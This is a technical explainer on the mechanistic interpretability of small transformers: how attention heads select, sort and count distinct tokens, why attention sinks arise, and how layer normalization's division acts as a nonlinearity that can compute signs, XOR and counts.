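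Wu, working on the same problem for ARC, sought an estimate instead of a guarantee. The model in Wu (2024), *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, takes ten different numbers from 1 to 64 and again has one head and a stream of length 32. For each possible maximum and final token, Wu uses the weights to compute how the scores of the maximum and of the other numbers are distributed, and summarizes each distribution with ten averages, one for each tenth. Wu then passes these averages through the softmax and on to the output logits, treating the smaller numbers as independent of one another.

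The resulting estimate of the average probability that the model assigns to the right answer was 0.99992, against a measured 0.99990. When Wu added random noise to every parameter, the estimates for 100 noisy copies were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Replacing the worst case with a typical case removes nearly all the slack that imperfect selection causes in the proofs, but unlike a proved lower bound, the estimate can exceed the true value.

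### Sorting by selection, and by balance

A head that selects the maximum needs only a small change to sort a list. At a machine-learning bootcamp in January 2023, Qi and Zhong trained one-head, attention-only models with about 15,000 parameters to sort short lists. One model takes ten different numbers from 0 to 14 and writes them in order, one at a time. The query comes from the number the model has just written. Numbers up to and including that one get very low scores, and among the rest, smaller numbers generally get higher scores. The head therefore selects the smallest number not yet written, and the OV circuit copies it. The model sorted all 3,003 possible sets of numbers correctly.

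The scores fit the training data more closely than the task requires. Neighbours in a sorted list of ten different numbers out of fifteen differ by at most 6, and the model gives numbers 7 or more above the last output less attention than the last output itself. It does the same for a number exactly 6 above, which could be the right answer. Only nine of the possible sorted lists contain a jump of 6, and Qi and Zhong think the model gets them right because it saw all of them in training.

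This method fails when numbers can repeat, because the next number may be equal to the last. The model for lists with repeats correctly sorted 98.6 percent of random lists and 96.8 percent of deliberately difficult ones. It sometimes moved on to the next value at the wrong point. Given six eights and four nines, for example, it wrote seven eights.

A model that sees the whole list at once, and fills in each position of the sorted list directly, found another method. Its head spreads attention almost evenly over the numbers from 0 to 8, and gives BOS a share that grows with the position $k$ to be filled (counting from 0). The output logit for each candidate value $x$ then behaves, up to scaling and shifting, like

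$$f_k(x) = \sum_i \min(0,\; a_i - x) + (k+0.5)\,x$$

where $a_i$ are the numbers in the list. The value with the highest logit is the right one. For the list 3 8 5 and $k=1$, the function rises with slope 1.5 up to 3, then with slope 0.5 up to 5, and falls after that. Its peak is at 5, the middle number. Each number in the list lowers the slope by 1 once $x$ has passed it, and the BOS term sets how many numbers it takes to turn the slope negative.

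No position receives nearly all of this head's attention, and BOS's share encodes the information about $k$. Qi and Zhong found two errors in a million difficult lists. For a list of one 0 and seven 9s, the model output 0, 5, 9 and so on. A copying head would be unlikely to produce the 5. But $f_1$ rises only gently between 0 and 9 for that list, so a small error in the weights can move the peak.

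Qi and Zhong suspect that the unsuccessful model combined the two methods. Its scores showed the filtering pattern early in training, then drifted partway toward even attention. When they stopped the previously written number from influencing the query, which rules out the filter, the model reached 100 percent accuracy. The unsuccessful model had apparently learned near-hard selection easily but had difficulty unlearning it.

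Graded attention can also solve a task that seems to require selecting one token. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, used sequences such as "John Mary John", where the answer is the name that occurs once. A one-layer model with a single head attended equally to the first two names and gave each a probability of about 50 percent. With two heads, the model solved all 60 possible sequences. One head again attended to the first two names and raised both of their logits. The other split its attention between the second occurrence of the repeated name and the name that occurs once, lowering the repeated name's logit and raising the other's. When the two heads' outputs were added, their contributions to the repeated name's logit largely canceled.

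### Counting distinct symbols

In May 2026, Bau Lab, the same group at Northeastern, set a harder puzzle called *Count Unique Tokens*. The model receives ten letters, each from a to j, and must output how many different letters occur. It has two layers with four heads each, a 32-dimensional residual stream, and no MLP, normalization or positional embeddings. The attention matrices account for 8,192 of its 9,600 parameters, and the embedding and unembedding account for the rest. The model was right on every count from 1 to 10 in a held-out test set.

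If letter $s$ occurs $n_s$ times, the answer is $\sum_s \min(1, n_s)$, so a second b in the list must add nothing. This cutoff is nonlinear, and the softmax is the only nonlinear operation in this network.

Enouen's *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle* (2026) presents a solution in which each of the four second-layer heads handles its own group of letters. They all act at the answer token, the last position, where the model outputs its prediction.

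| Letters | Second-layer head | What the head does |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | attends to b if present, otherwise to BOS |
| f | 1 | attends to f if present, otherwise to g, d or h |
| a, d, g, h | 2 | attends to a late position where the first layer has recorded which of the four occurred |
| c, e, i, j | 3 | attends less to BOS for each of the four that occurs |

To test this division, Enouen replaced one head's output at a time with its average, a procedure called mean ablation. On inputs with letters from that head's group, accuracy fell to zero. On inputs without them it stayed at 100 percent. The predicted count fell by roughly the number of different letters from the group, as it should if the four heads' contributions simply add up. (For this to work, the average must have been close to what the head outputs when its letters are absent.)

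In the first layer, the letter b attends only to itself or to BOS, and no other letter attends to b, so the residual stream at b positions is distinctive. Head 0 of the second layer attends to b if it is present and to BOS if it is not, with a weight of 1.000 in either case. Replacing BOS's value vector with b's shifts the output logits up by one count.

This is a *presence test*, and a little arithmetic shows why repeats don't matter. Suppose each b leads BOS by a score gap $\Delta$ and everything else scores far lower. With $m$ copies of b, their combined weight is

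$$w = \frac{m\,e^{\Delta}}{1 + m\,e^{\Delta}}$$

and the head outputs $W_{OV}\,x_{\text{BOS}} + w\,(W_{OV}\,x_{\text{b}} - W_{OV}\,x_{\text{BOS}})$. Everything the head can add to the count is in $w$.

| Copies of b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on b at gap 2 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.937 | 0.974 | 0.987 |
| Weight on b at gap 8 | 0 | 0.9997 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |

At a gap of 8, the first b raises the weight from 0 to 0.9997, and the next four together add about 0.0003. The head's output therefore indicates whether b is present but contains almost no information about how many copies there are. At a gap of 2, the output retains some information about the count, and at a gap of 0 the weight is $m/(m+1)$, which a model can use to count copies. The gap of 8 is an example rather than a measurement, but the trained head must have a similar gap, because the weight on a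 single b rounds to 1.000 only when its gap over BOS is at least 7.6.

When b is absent, BOS must score well above the other tokens. If it scores 8 higher than each of the ten letters and the answer token, it gets 99.6 percent of the attention. The head therefore needs three well-separated score levels, with b highest, BOS in the middle and everything else lowest. An explanation that treats the attention pattern as fixed leaves out this switch between b and BOS.

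**The letter f.** Head 1 tests for f in the same way, but when f is absent it falls back on the ordinary letters g, d and h. The difference between the two value vectors again corresponds to one count. An input of only a's contains none of these four letters, so the head must have another fallback that Enouen's summary omits.

The presence tests for a, d, g and h happen in the first layer, where each of the four heads detects one of these letters. Once an a has occurred, for instance, every later letter other than b and f attends to it with a weight of 1.000 and receives its value vector. The model has no positional embeddings, so all a's enter the first layer as identical vectors, and three have the same effect as one. The streams at later positions therefore record which of the four letters have occurred so far.

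Head 2 in the second layer has to attend to a position where the record is complete. Its scores are higher for positions with fuller records, which favours late positions even though the embeddings don't encode position. Enouen checked this by forcing all of the head's attention onto one position. Accuracy was 100 percent when that was the last position that is not a b or an f, and 0.2 percent when it was the first such position. The head's contribution to the count grows with each of the four letters present.

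**The letters c, e, i and j.** The same four first-layer heads behave differently when the query comes from the answer token. They attend to i, j, c and e respectively, and add their outputs to the answer token's stream, which supplies the query for the second layer. Each letter adds a vector that points almost exactly against the query's usual direction (cosine similarity about −0.98), which shortens the query.

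Head 3 normally attends to BOS, whose value vector favours low counts. As the query shrinks, so does its dot product with BOS's key. The dot product is 19.2 when none of the four letters is present, and 11.6, 8.9, 6.3 and 3.6 when one, two, three and four are present. The head therefore attends less to BOS, which weakens BOS's effect on the output, and the predicted count rises by about one for each letter.

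This only works if the softmax is not saturated, and the unscaled scores of 19.2 and 11.6 look too large for that. If the model divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ in the usual way, with $d_k = 8$, the five scores become 6.8, 4.1, 3.1, 2.2 and 1.3. If eleven other positions all scored zero, BOS would get about 99, 85, 68, 46 and 25 percent of the attention, which are fairly even steps. This is only a plausibility check, because the real scores of the other positions will differ and will change with the query.

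In all four groups, near-hard attention discards the number of copies. This happens in the second layer for b and f, and in the first layer for the other eight letters. Head 3 then uses graded attention to add up four yes-or-no results from the first layer.

The ablations show that each second-layer head is necessary for its group. The forced-attention test directly supports the account of head 2, since accuracy stayed at 100 percent when Enouen forced the first-layer heads to pass on their assigned letters for c, e, i and j. The evidence for the next step, from a shorter query to a higher count, consists only of measured trends, because no intervention tested it. Gross and colleagues could check their account of the maximum on 151 models, but this solution is one analyst's account of one trained model, so it is not known whether a second training run would divide the letters in the same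 way or use presence tests at all.

### Why softmax needs a fallback

A presence test needs a fallback token because softmax weights always add up to one. Even when there is no b, the head must attend to some token, and it outputs that token's value vector. BOS works well as the fallback because, as the first token, it can attend only to itself, so its residual stream at each layer is the same for every input. A head that attends to BOS therefore always outputs the same vector, which the rest of the network can treat as "absent".

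Heads in language models often put most of their attention on BOS or another early token regardless of its content, a pattern known as an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) examines whether this is an accident of training or a requirement of the architecture. The task has one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the token vectors so far except BOS, and everywhere else it must output zero.

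For a single softmax layer, Ran-Milo proved that a small enough error forces a sink. With probability as close to 1 as one likes, the weight on BOS is at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every position other than the trigger. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at some ordinary position, a fixed share of the attention goes to a content token instead of BOS.
2. The output there must be almost zero, so the value matrix must map that token's vector to almost zero. This has to hold for a sizeable share of all possible content.
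3. At the trigger, the head has to output the average of the same kind of vectors, through the same value matrix. It can't, because the matrix has erased the differences between them.

The result is weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees a sink in at least one layer at one or more ordinary positions. Ran-Milo also built an attention layer that replaces the softmax with a ReLU, so the weights no longer have to add to one. This layer solves the task exactly with no attention on BOS at any ordinary position. Trained models behaved the same way. One-layer softmax models put nearly all their attention on BOS when there was no trigger, and ReLU models did not.

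Ran-Milo points to heads in large models that seem to follow this pattern. One in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to BOS. Another, in Llama 2 7B, spreads its attention across tokens in program code but concentrates it on the first token in Wikipedia text.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the distinct-symbol model, because it concerns heads whose default output must be zero. Head 0 in Enouen's account only needs a default that differs from its output for b, and head 1 uses ordinary letters as its fallback. The constraint behind the theorem, that attention withheld from one position has to go to another, still applies.

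Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, object to Ran-Milo's assumption that any two tokens that can occur together somewhere in a sequence can also occur at positions 2 and 3. This is a strong requirement for real text. They prove a more general result without it: under conditions that they checked in pretrained language models, a head outputs zero for some of its tokens exactly when those tokens attend to the sink.

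A head that only needs to keep positions from exchanging information can also let each token attend to itself. Súkeník and colleagues find this pattern in pretrained transformers too, though less often than sinks. They explain the difference by noting that sinks usually need smaller weights, and training penalizes large ones. The distinct-symbol model uses both patterns. In its first layer, b attends only to itself or BOS, and f gives itself 62 percent of its attention, which keeps the two letters recognizable to the second-layer heads that test for them.

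## Layer normalization's division as a nonlinear function

Most transformers, unlike the model that counts distinct letters, have layer normalization. Elhage and colleagues could leave it out of their equations partly because dividing a vector by a number does not change the vector's direction. But each vector has its own divisor, so the division changes the vectors' positions relative to one another. For example, the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1) are evenly spaced along a line. Dividing each by its length changes their first coordinates to 0, 0.71, 0.89 and 0.95. The steps between these coordinates are 0.71, 0.19 and 0.05, whereas a linear map would have kept the steps equal.

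### From a vector to a point on a sphere

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, split layer normalization into a projection and a scaling, leaving aside the gain and bias. The projection is the mean subtraction, a linear step that moves the vector onto the hyperplane at right angles to (1, 1, …, 1), where the components add up to zero. The scaling then divides by the standard deviation, which is the length of the centred vector divided by $\sqrt d$:

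$$\sigma = \frac{\|x-\mu\|}{\sqrt d}$$

Layer normalization's division rescales the mean-centered input to length $\sqrt d$, so all outputs lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ inside the hyperplane of zero-mean vectors. This division is the only nonlinear step. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so its outputs lie on a sphere in the full space.

The learned gain usually deforms this sphere, which stays a sphere only if all entries of the gain have the same absolute value (*Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, 2026).

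The hyperplane has one dimension fewer than the full space, and the surface of the sphere within it has one fewer again. The outputs of layer normalization therefore lie on a circle when there are three components, and at one of two points when there are two.

### The sign of a difference

For the vector $(a, b)$, subtracting the mean leaves $(\delta, -\delta)$ with $\delta = (a-b)/2$. The standard deviation is $|\delta|$, so the output is

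$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(a,b) = \left(\frac{\delta}{|\delta|},\; -\frac{\delta}{|\delta|}\right) = \big(\mathrm{sign}(a-b),\; -\mathrm{sign}(a-b)\big)$$

The inputs (5, 3) and (3.001, 3) both give (1, −1). All that remains of the two numbers is which one is larger.

In practice, the stability constant $\epsilon$ turns this jump into a steep slope. The first output becomes $\delta/\sqrt{\delta^2+\epsilon}$, which for $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ gives:

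| Difference $a-b$ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 0.156 | 0.845 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

Layer normalization can also compute the sign function on longer vectors. Brody and colleagues show that it maps every plane containing the direction (1, 1, …, 1) to two points. *Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives explicit weights for getting the sign of $wx+b$ from a layer of any width $n$. These weights set one component to $wx+b$, another to its negative, and the rest to zero. Normalization then turns the first of these components into $\sqrt{n/2}$ times the sign.

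A network can use layer normalization's division to make a tiny difference large. Yang and colleagues describe a way to compare two numbers by subtracting them and normalizing the result to ±1. Since the division acts on the whole vector, an MLP first has to clip every component to the same small size, $+\delta$ or $-\delta$. The method assumes that $\epsilon$ is zero. With $\delta = 0.001$ and the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, the outputs would be ±0.30 instead of ±1. A proof that sets $\epsilon$ to zero can therefore rely on unlimited amplification, which a trained network does not have.

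The steep slope can also disrupt training. In *A Visual Case Study of the Training Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2024) trained a one-layer transformer with two-dimensional embeddings so that they could plot every vector. The task was to add the first five of twelve numbers modulo 2 or 3. When a vector was close to the origin, a small update could move its normalized version far around the circle, and the loss jumped. They suggest smoothing the normalization so that it shrinks short vectors toward zero, as $\epsilon$ already does for very short vectors.

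### Saturation against a reference

In the two-component case, $\sqrt\epsilon$ determines how large a difference must be before the output settles near ±1. In a longer vector, the other components can take over this role. Suppose a vector contains a variable $x$, a constant $c$ and their negatives. The mean of $(x, -x, c, -c)$ is zero and its variance is $(x^2+c^2)/2$, so the first and third outputs are

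$$\sqrt2\,\frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+c^2}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt2\,\frac{c}{\sqrt{x^2+c^2}}$$

Without the factor $\sqrt2$, they depend on the ratio of $x$ to the reference $c$ like this:

| $x/c$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/\sqrt{x^2+c^2}$ | 0.100 | 0.447 | 0.707 | 0.894 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| $c/\sqrt{x^2+c^2}$ | 0.995 | 0.894 | 0.707 | 0.447 | 0.196 | 0.100 |

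While $x$ is much smaller than $c$, the first output is almost proportional to $x$. Once $x$ is large compared with $c$, it dominates the normalization scale and the output levels off, which is called normalization saturation. Doubling $x$ from $5c$ to $10c$ changes the output by only 0.014. Meanwhile, the output for $c$ falls roughly as $c/|x|$ even though $c$ itself has not changed, so one large component suppresses all the others.

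Normalization saturates much more slowly than softmax. The first output comes within 1 percent of its limit when $x$ is about 7 times the reference, and within 0.01 percent when $x$ is about 71 times the reference. A softmax over two positions reaches the same precision at score gaps of 4.6 and 9.2. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore requires a tenfold larger $x$ for normalization, but only an extra 4.6 in the score gap for softmax. A softmax can select a position almost exactly with a moderate score gap, while normalization gives a nearly exact sign only when the reference is very small compared with the signal.

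A large reference instead makes the division almost linear. In *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization*, Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026) append a large constant $M$ to a vector, apply RMSNorm and multiply the result back up. They prove that this approximates any linear map on a bounded set of inputs, with an error that shrinks as $1/M^2$. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the largest error is about 0.5 percent of $x$ for $M = 10$ and 0.005 percent for $M = 100$. The division can therefore be almost linear or almost a sign function, depending on how much of the vector stays constant from input to input. Treating the normalization scale as fixed is a good approximation in the first case but not in the second.

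### Stretching and folding

A linear layer before the normalization can move the data into either regime. Simply scaling or shifting a coordinate produces quite different functions.

In *stretching*, the layer multiplies one coordinate by a factor. Suppose points are spread evenly around the unit circle, their $x$ coordinates are multiplied by 5, and each point is rescaled to length 1. A point at $x = 0.5$ moves to $x = 0.94$, and one at −0.5 moves to −0.94. The share of points with $|x| > 0.9$ rises from 29 to 75 percent. Most points are now near $x = 1$ or $x = -1$, so their new $x$ coordinates are close to the signs of the old ones. A larger factor makes them closer.

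In *folding*, the layer adds a constant instead. If it shifts the circle by 2 in the $x$ direction and rescales again, the leftmost point (−1, 0) and the rightmost point (1, 0) both land at (1, 0). The top point (0, 1) lands at $x = 0.89$. The new $x$ is therefore high for both extremes and lower in between, like a rough, lopsided absolute value. Its lowest value, 0.87, occurs at an old $x$ of −0.5.

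The fold is symmetric if the points lie on a straight line that does not pass through the origin. The second output for the point $(x, c)$ is then $c/\sqrt{x^2+c^2}$, as in the bottom row of the table above. This output depends on $x$ only through $x^2$, so $x$ and $-x$ give the same value.

Networks can learn to use these moves through gradient descent. A small classifier with three neurons per layer, whose only nonlinearities were two normalizations, learned to separate two interleaved spirals. Its last hidden layer placed one class in a cap on the sphere and the other in a ring around the cap, so that a flat plane could separate them. A deeper network of the same kind did almost as well on a sphere cut into eight parts, with neighbouring parts in opposite classes. Neither of these trained networks is a transformer.

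### XOR with one division

XOR, the function that tells whether two inputs differ, is the standard example of a task that no linear classifier can do. Let the inputs be 1 or −1, and let $f$ be any linear function of them, with or without a constant. Then

$$f(1,1) + f(-1,-1) = f(1,-1) + f(-1,1)$$

so $f$ cannot be above a threshold for both pairs that differ and below it for both pairs that agree.

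One layer normalization is enough to solve the task. Let $s = x_1 + x_2$, and let a linear layer produce the vector $(s, -s, 1, -1)$. This is the vector from the discussion of saturation, with a reference of 1. Its variance is $(s^2+1)/2$, so the third output is

$$\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt{s^2+1}}$$

| Inputs | $s$ | After layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | (1.26, −1.26, **0.63**, −0.63) |
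| 1 and −1, in either order | 0 | (0, 0, **1.41**, −1.41) |
| −1 and −1 | −2 | (−1.26, 1.26, **0.63**, −0.63) |

The third output is greater than 1 exactly when the inputs differ. Before the normalization, the third component was 1 in all four cases, so the output's information about the inputs comes entirely from the divisor. Holding the normalization scale fixed at its value for one case would make the third output the same in all four, and it would no longer compute XOR.

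These weights are set by hand, and the vector in the example contains nothing else. In a residual stream, every other component at that position also contributes to the divisor. If the stream has twelve more components, each equal to 1 or −1 and adding up to zero, the third output is 1.07 when the inputs differ and 0.85 when they agree. A threshold can still separate the two cases, but the larger value is now only 1.25 times the smaller one, down from 2.24 times. Yang and colleagues solve the same problem in a related construction by adding a linear map before the normalization to mask the irrelevant components, but standard transformers lack this map.

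### Networks with no other nonlinearity

Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, build XOR from the same kind of fold, and go on to show how far repeated folds can go. They consider networks made only of linear layers and layer normalizations, with three neurons per layer. For any $m$ samples with any assignment of two labels, some network of this kind with at most $m-2$ normalizations classifies every sample correctly. The proof constructs the weights as follows:

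1. Project all the samples onto a line so that no two of them coincide.
2. Take the leftmost point and the nearest point to its right with the same label. Shift the line so that the two are equally far from zero, on opposite sides, and raise it above the origin by that same distance.
3. Normalize, which puts all the points on a circle. The two chosen points are now at the same height, so keeping only the heights merges them.
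4. Use the heights as positions on a new line and repeat, until one threshold separates the two labels.

A fold can merge only points that are mirror images about the midpoint of the chosen pair. Every point between the chosen two has the other label, so these points can merge only with one another. Points to the right of the pair have nothing to merge with, because no point lies to the left of the leftmost one. No step therefore merges two different labels. Each step removes at least one point, which gives the limit of $m-2$. The circle needs two dimensions, and the third neuron replaces the one lost when layer normalization subtracts the mean. With more than two labels, an additional step between folds prevents wrong merges, and the network needs at most $2m$ normalizations.

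The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training evidently achieves much less than such weights would allow. Ni and colleagues tested this by giving random labels to the images in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network can fit such labels only by memorizing them. The best linear classifier reached 18.5 percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and 15.4 percent on MNIST. Deep linear networks did no better, and neither did networks with batch normalization, which normalizes each neuron across a batch of examples. Networks with layer normalization and 256 neurons per layer reached 55.9 percent on CIFAR-10, which only a nonlinear network could do. On MNIST, they reached 19.4 percent, and the shallower ones did not beat the linear classifier.

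Ni and colleagues got much better results when they divided each layer into groups of neurons and normalized each group separately. An eight-layer network with 32 groups of eight neurons memorized both sets of random labels perfectly. Performance collapsed with 128 groups of two. A group of two can output only a sign after normalization. The sign function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent gets almost no signal from it.

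Why should groups help so much? If the input is a single number $x$, every weighted sum of the outputs of one normalization has the form

$$\frac{\alpha x+\beta}{\sqrt{a x^2 + b x + c}} + \text{constant}$$

because all the outputs share one divisor. The derivative of this function has a numerator that is linear in $x$, so the function can turn around at most once. A wider layer changes the coefficients but adds no further turns. In their 2025 paper, Ni and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and one normalization, however wide, cannot approximate $\cos(\pi x)$ to within an error of 1. Many small normalizations side by side can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

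Layer normalization in a standard transformer uses one divisor for the whole stream at each position, so it provides only a very limited nonlinear function at any one layer. A model that used it to compute would need either several layers or an encoding suited to a single fold, as in the XOR example.

Normalizing channels in separate groups can replace the activation functions of an image classifier. Ni and colleagues removed every ReLU from a ResNet, a common convolutional network, and trained it on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels. Without normalization, it did no better than guessing. With layer normalization, it classified 62.9 percent of the test images correctly. This rose to 86.7 percent when the channels at each image position were normalized in sixteen separate groups. In 2025 they replaced the activation functions in the MLPs of a small vision transformer with grouped normalizations,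 and it reached 69.7 percent test accuracy, compared with 71.6 percent for the ordinary version. *The Affine Divergence* (2025) also reports nonlinear behaviour in trained networks whose only nonlinearity is a normalizer, and argues for treating normalizers as activation functions.

In all these experiments, normalization was the only nonlinear operation available where the network needed one. They establish that gradient descent can train through the division and make use of it, but they don't show whether a transformer with softmaxes and ordinary MLPs, which has easier options, relies on the division.

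### How normalization limits attention scores

In a pre-norm transformer, every attention layer reads normalized vectors, so their geometry affects how sharply a head can select. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, analyse the barest case, in which the normalization has no gain or bias, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are identity matrices. Queries and keys then all have length $\sqrt d$. Their dot product lies between $-d$ and $d$, and dividing by $\sqrt d$ gives a score between $-\sqrt d$ and $\sqrt d$. The score gap can be at most $2\sqrt d$, so by the score-gap formula the winner among $n$ positions gets at most

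$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-2\sqrt d}}$$

| Dimension $d$ | Largest gap | Winner's maximum weight, 10 positions | 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 16 | 1.000 | 0.9999 |

Even these maxima assume that the winning key points exactly along the query and every other key points in exactly the opposite direction. If the other keys are at right angles to the query instead, the gap in four dimensions is 2, and the winning key among ten gets a weight of 0.45. The limit is therefore severe for tiny models and hardly matters for large ones. In Shaffy and colleagues' model, the limit also means that beyond a certain input length, no weights let the head count correctly with a linear readout rounded to the nearest whole number.

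A learned gain removes the limit. If every entry of the gain is $g$, all the normalized vectors become $g$ times as long and all the scores $g^2$ times as large. With $d = 4$, a gain of 1.5 raises the largest possible gap between scores from 4 to 9, and the largest possible weight on one of ten positions from 0.86 to 0.999. Multiplying the scores by $g^2$ is the same as dividing them by a temperature of $1/g^2$. Shaffy and colleagues show that learning $W_Q$ and $W_K$ also removes the limit. A standard transformer learns the gain and both matrices, so normalization does not prevent its heads from approaching hard selection.

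Normalization removes the effect of the input's length, so a token can't sharpen its own attention by having a longer vector. Without normalization, doubling the vector at the query position doubles all of that position's scores, which makes the head's attention sharper. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) makes this point about a variant that applies RMSNorm to each head's queries and keys just before the dot product. In that variant, the learned gains set the range of the scores.

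An earlier variant shows why some such parameter is necessary. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) rescales queries and keys so that each score is the cosine of the angle between them, which lies between −1 and 1. Two scores can then differ by at most 2, and a head that used them directly could put at most 45 percent of its attention on one position out of ten. The method therefore multiplies the cosines by a learned number instead of using the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. This number must be at least 3.4 for a head to put 99 percent of its attention on one position out of ten.

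The score gap can vary even when the whole vector has a fixed length, because a head usually responds to only part of the vector. Suppose the component it responds to has size 3 and the rest of the vector has length 4. The total length is 5, so the ratio of the component to the total is 0.6. If the rest grows to 10, the ratio drops to 0.29. When this happens to all the keys that a head compares, the gaps between their scores shrink by more than half. If it also happens to the query, less than a quarter of the original gap remains. Content that the head doesn't respond to can therefore bring it out of saturation, unless the gap was wide enough to begin with.

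### Equal attention and unselectable keys

Brody and colleagues argue that both steps of layer normalization, the projection and the scaling, help the attention that follows. After the projection, every normalized vector is orthogonal to (1, 1, …, 1). If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together map the current token's vector to a query along that direction, that query scores zero with every key, and the head attends equally to all positions. The output is then an exact average of the value vectors, which helps find the most common token in a sequence.

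They tested this on sequences of 50 tokens from 20 classes, with a one-layer, one-head transformer of dimension 8 and 584 parameters. In ten training runs with ordinary layer normalization, the queries turned toward (1, 1, …, 1). In ten runs without the mean subtraction, the model also learned the task but took about three times as many steps. A query of zero length would also produce equal attention, so the projection gives the head no new ability, but it does affect how easily the model learns the solution.

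The scaling step also prevents keys from being *unselectable*, Brody and colleagues' term for a key that no query can give the highest score. Suppose three keys are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, −3), and a fourth is (1, 1). The fourth is a weighted average of the others, with weights 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. Since scores are linear in the key, its score is the same weighted average of their scores for any query, so it can never be the highest. In general, a key is unselectable if it lies inside the convex hull of the others, the region made up of all their weighted averages.

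Rescaling the four keys to equal length puts them on a circle, and no point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it. The query (1, 1) now gives the fourth key the highest score. Points on a sphere in any dimension have the same property, so after normalization every key has some query that scores it highest, unless another key coincides with it.

To test whether this matters in practice, Brody and colleagues trained four-layer language models of dimension 8 on Wikipedia. Without the scaling step, 51 percent of the keys in the first layer and 32 to 37 percent in the other three were unselectable, compared with none when scaling was included. The model without scaling also had higher training and test losses. That difference is harder to interpret, because scaling helps training in other ways and an unselectable key can still receive attention, though never the most.

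Brody and colleagues found both effects mainly in small models. In a space with many dimensions, a vector is less likely to lie inside the convex hull of the others, and a large model can learn other ways to attend equally. Their definition also allows any vector of the stream's full dimension as a query. A head compares queries and keys in only $d_k$ dimensions, often far fewer than the stream has, and projecting the keys into this smaller space can put some of them back inside the hull of the others. If $d_k = 1$, the keys are numbers on a line, and only the largest and smallest can get the highest attention score.

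A head may have difficulty selecting a key even when the key is selectable. Yang and colleagues describe the *layer-norm hash*, which is used to look up an item by its number. It stores the number $x$ as the normalized version of $(x, 1, -x, -1)$, which is the XOR vector in a different order. All the hashes have the same length, so a query that is the hash of 3 has its highest dot product with the key that is also the hash of 3. That product is 4, while the product with the hash of 4 is 3.988. When the query is the hash of 10, its products with the hashes of 10 and 11 differ by only 0.00016. To give the correct one of these two keys 99 percent of the attention, the head would have to multiply its scores by about 28,000. The lookup is exact with average-hard attention, but Yang and colleagues note that with a softmax the error becomes considerable as the numbers grow.

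## Counting and parity by division

Softmax and layer normalization both divide by a quantity that depends on the input. A softmax head therefore outputs an average rather than a total, and layer normalization gives a vector the same length however many counted items went into it. A network can sometimes still recover the count from the divisor, which depends on it.

### A mean has the sign of the total

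A one-layer transformer from a puzzle by Callum McDougall takes a list of whole numbers and classifies the sum so far at each position as negative, zero or positive. For the list 2, −3, 1, 4, the answers are positive, negative, zero and positive. The model's single head attends equally to all the numbers so far. Wilhelm proves in *How a Transformer Computes the Cumulative Sum Sign* that such a head is equivalent to one linear map applied to the mean of its inputs.

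The mean is 4/3 for both (1, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2), although the totals are 4 and 8. The model therefore can't distinguish the list from its repetition, but this task doesn't require it to, because a mean always has the same sign as the total. However, a small total in a long list gives a mean close to 0. A sum of 1 over twenty numbers gives 0.05, for example, while a mean of 0 should produce a different answer. The MLP amplifies this small difference through neurons that respond to a positive mean and raise the "positive" output logit, and others that respond to a negative mean and raise the "negative" one.

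The task doesn't require the MLP. Wilhelm removed it from the trained model, rewired the remaining weights by hand and kept 100 percent accuracy, then designed an attention-only circuit with 38 weights and a lower loss than the original. A linear read-out can give the right answer if the output logits for negative, zero and positive are $-m$, $c$ and $m$, where $m$ is the mean and $c$ is a constant between 0 and $1/L$ for a maximum list length $L$. The correct logit is then always the highest, but the margin shrinks as lists get longer, and a fixed $c$ eventually fails.

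### A fallback token makes the count recoverable

Suppose a head attends to $n$ copies of a symbol and to one fallback token, and all other scores are far lower. Let $\gamma$ be the fallback token's weight relative to a single copy, which is $e$ raised to the difference between their scores. The copies together receive

$$w = \frac{n}{n+\gamma}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \gamma\,\frac{w}{1-w}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, one copy gets 1/2 of the attention, two copies get 2/3 and three get 3/4. Dividing each share by the fallback token's share recovers the counts 1, 2 and 3. Repeating the list now changes the result, since six copies get 6/7 of the attention. The fallback token occurs only once, so it provides a fixed amount to compare the copies with.

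The presence tests for distinct letters correspond to a very small $\gamma$, where the first copy already receives nearly all the attention. With $\gamma = 100$, the shares for one, two and three copies are 0.0099, 0.0196 and 0.0291, which are almost evenly spaced. The score gap alone can therefore determine whether a head detects a symbol or counts it.

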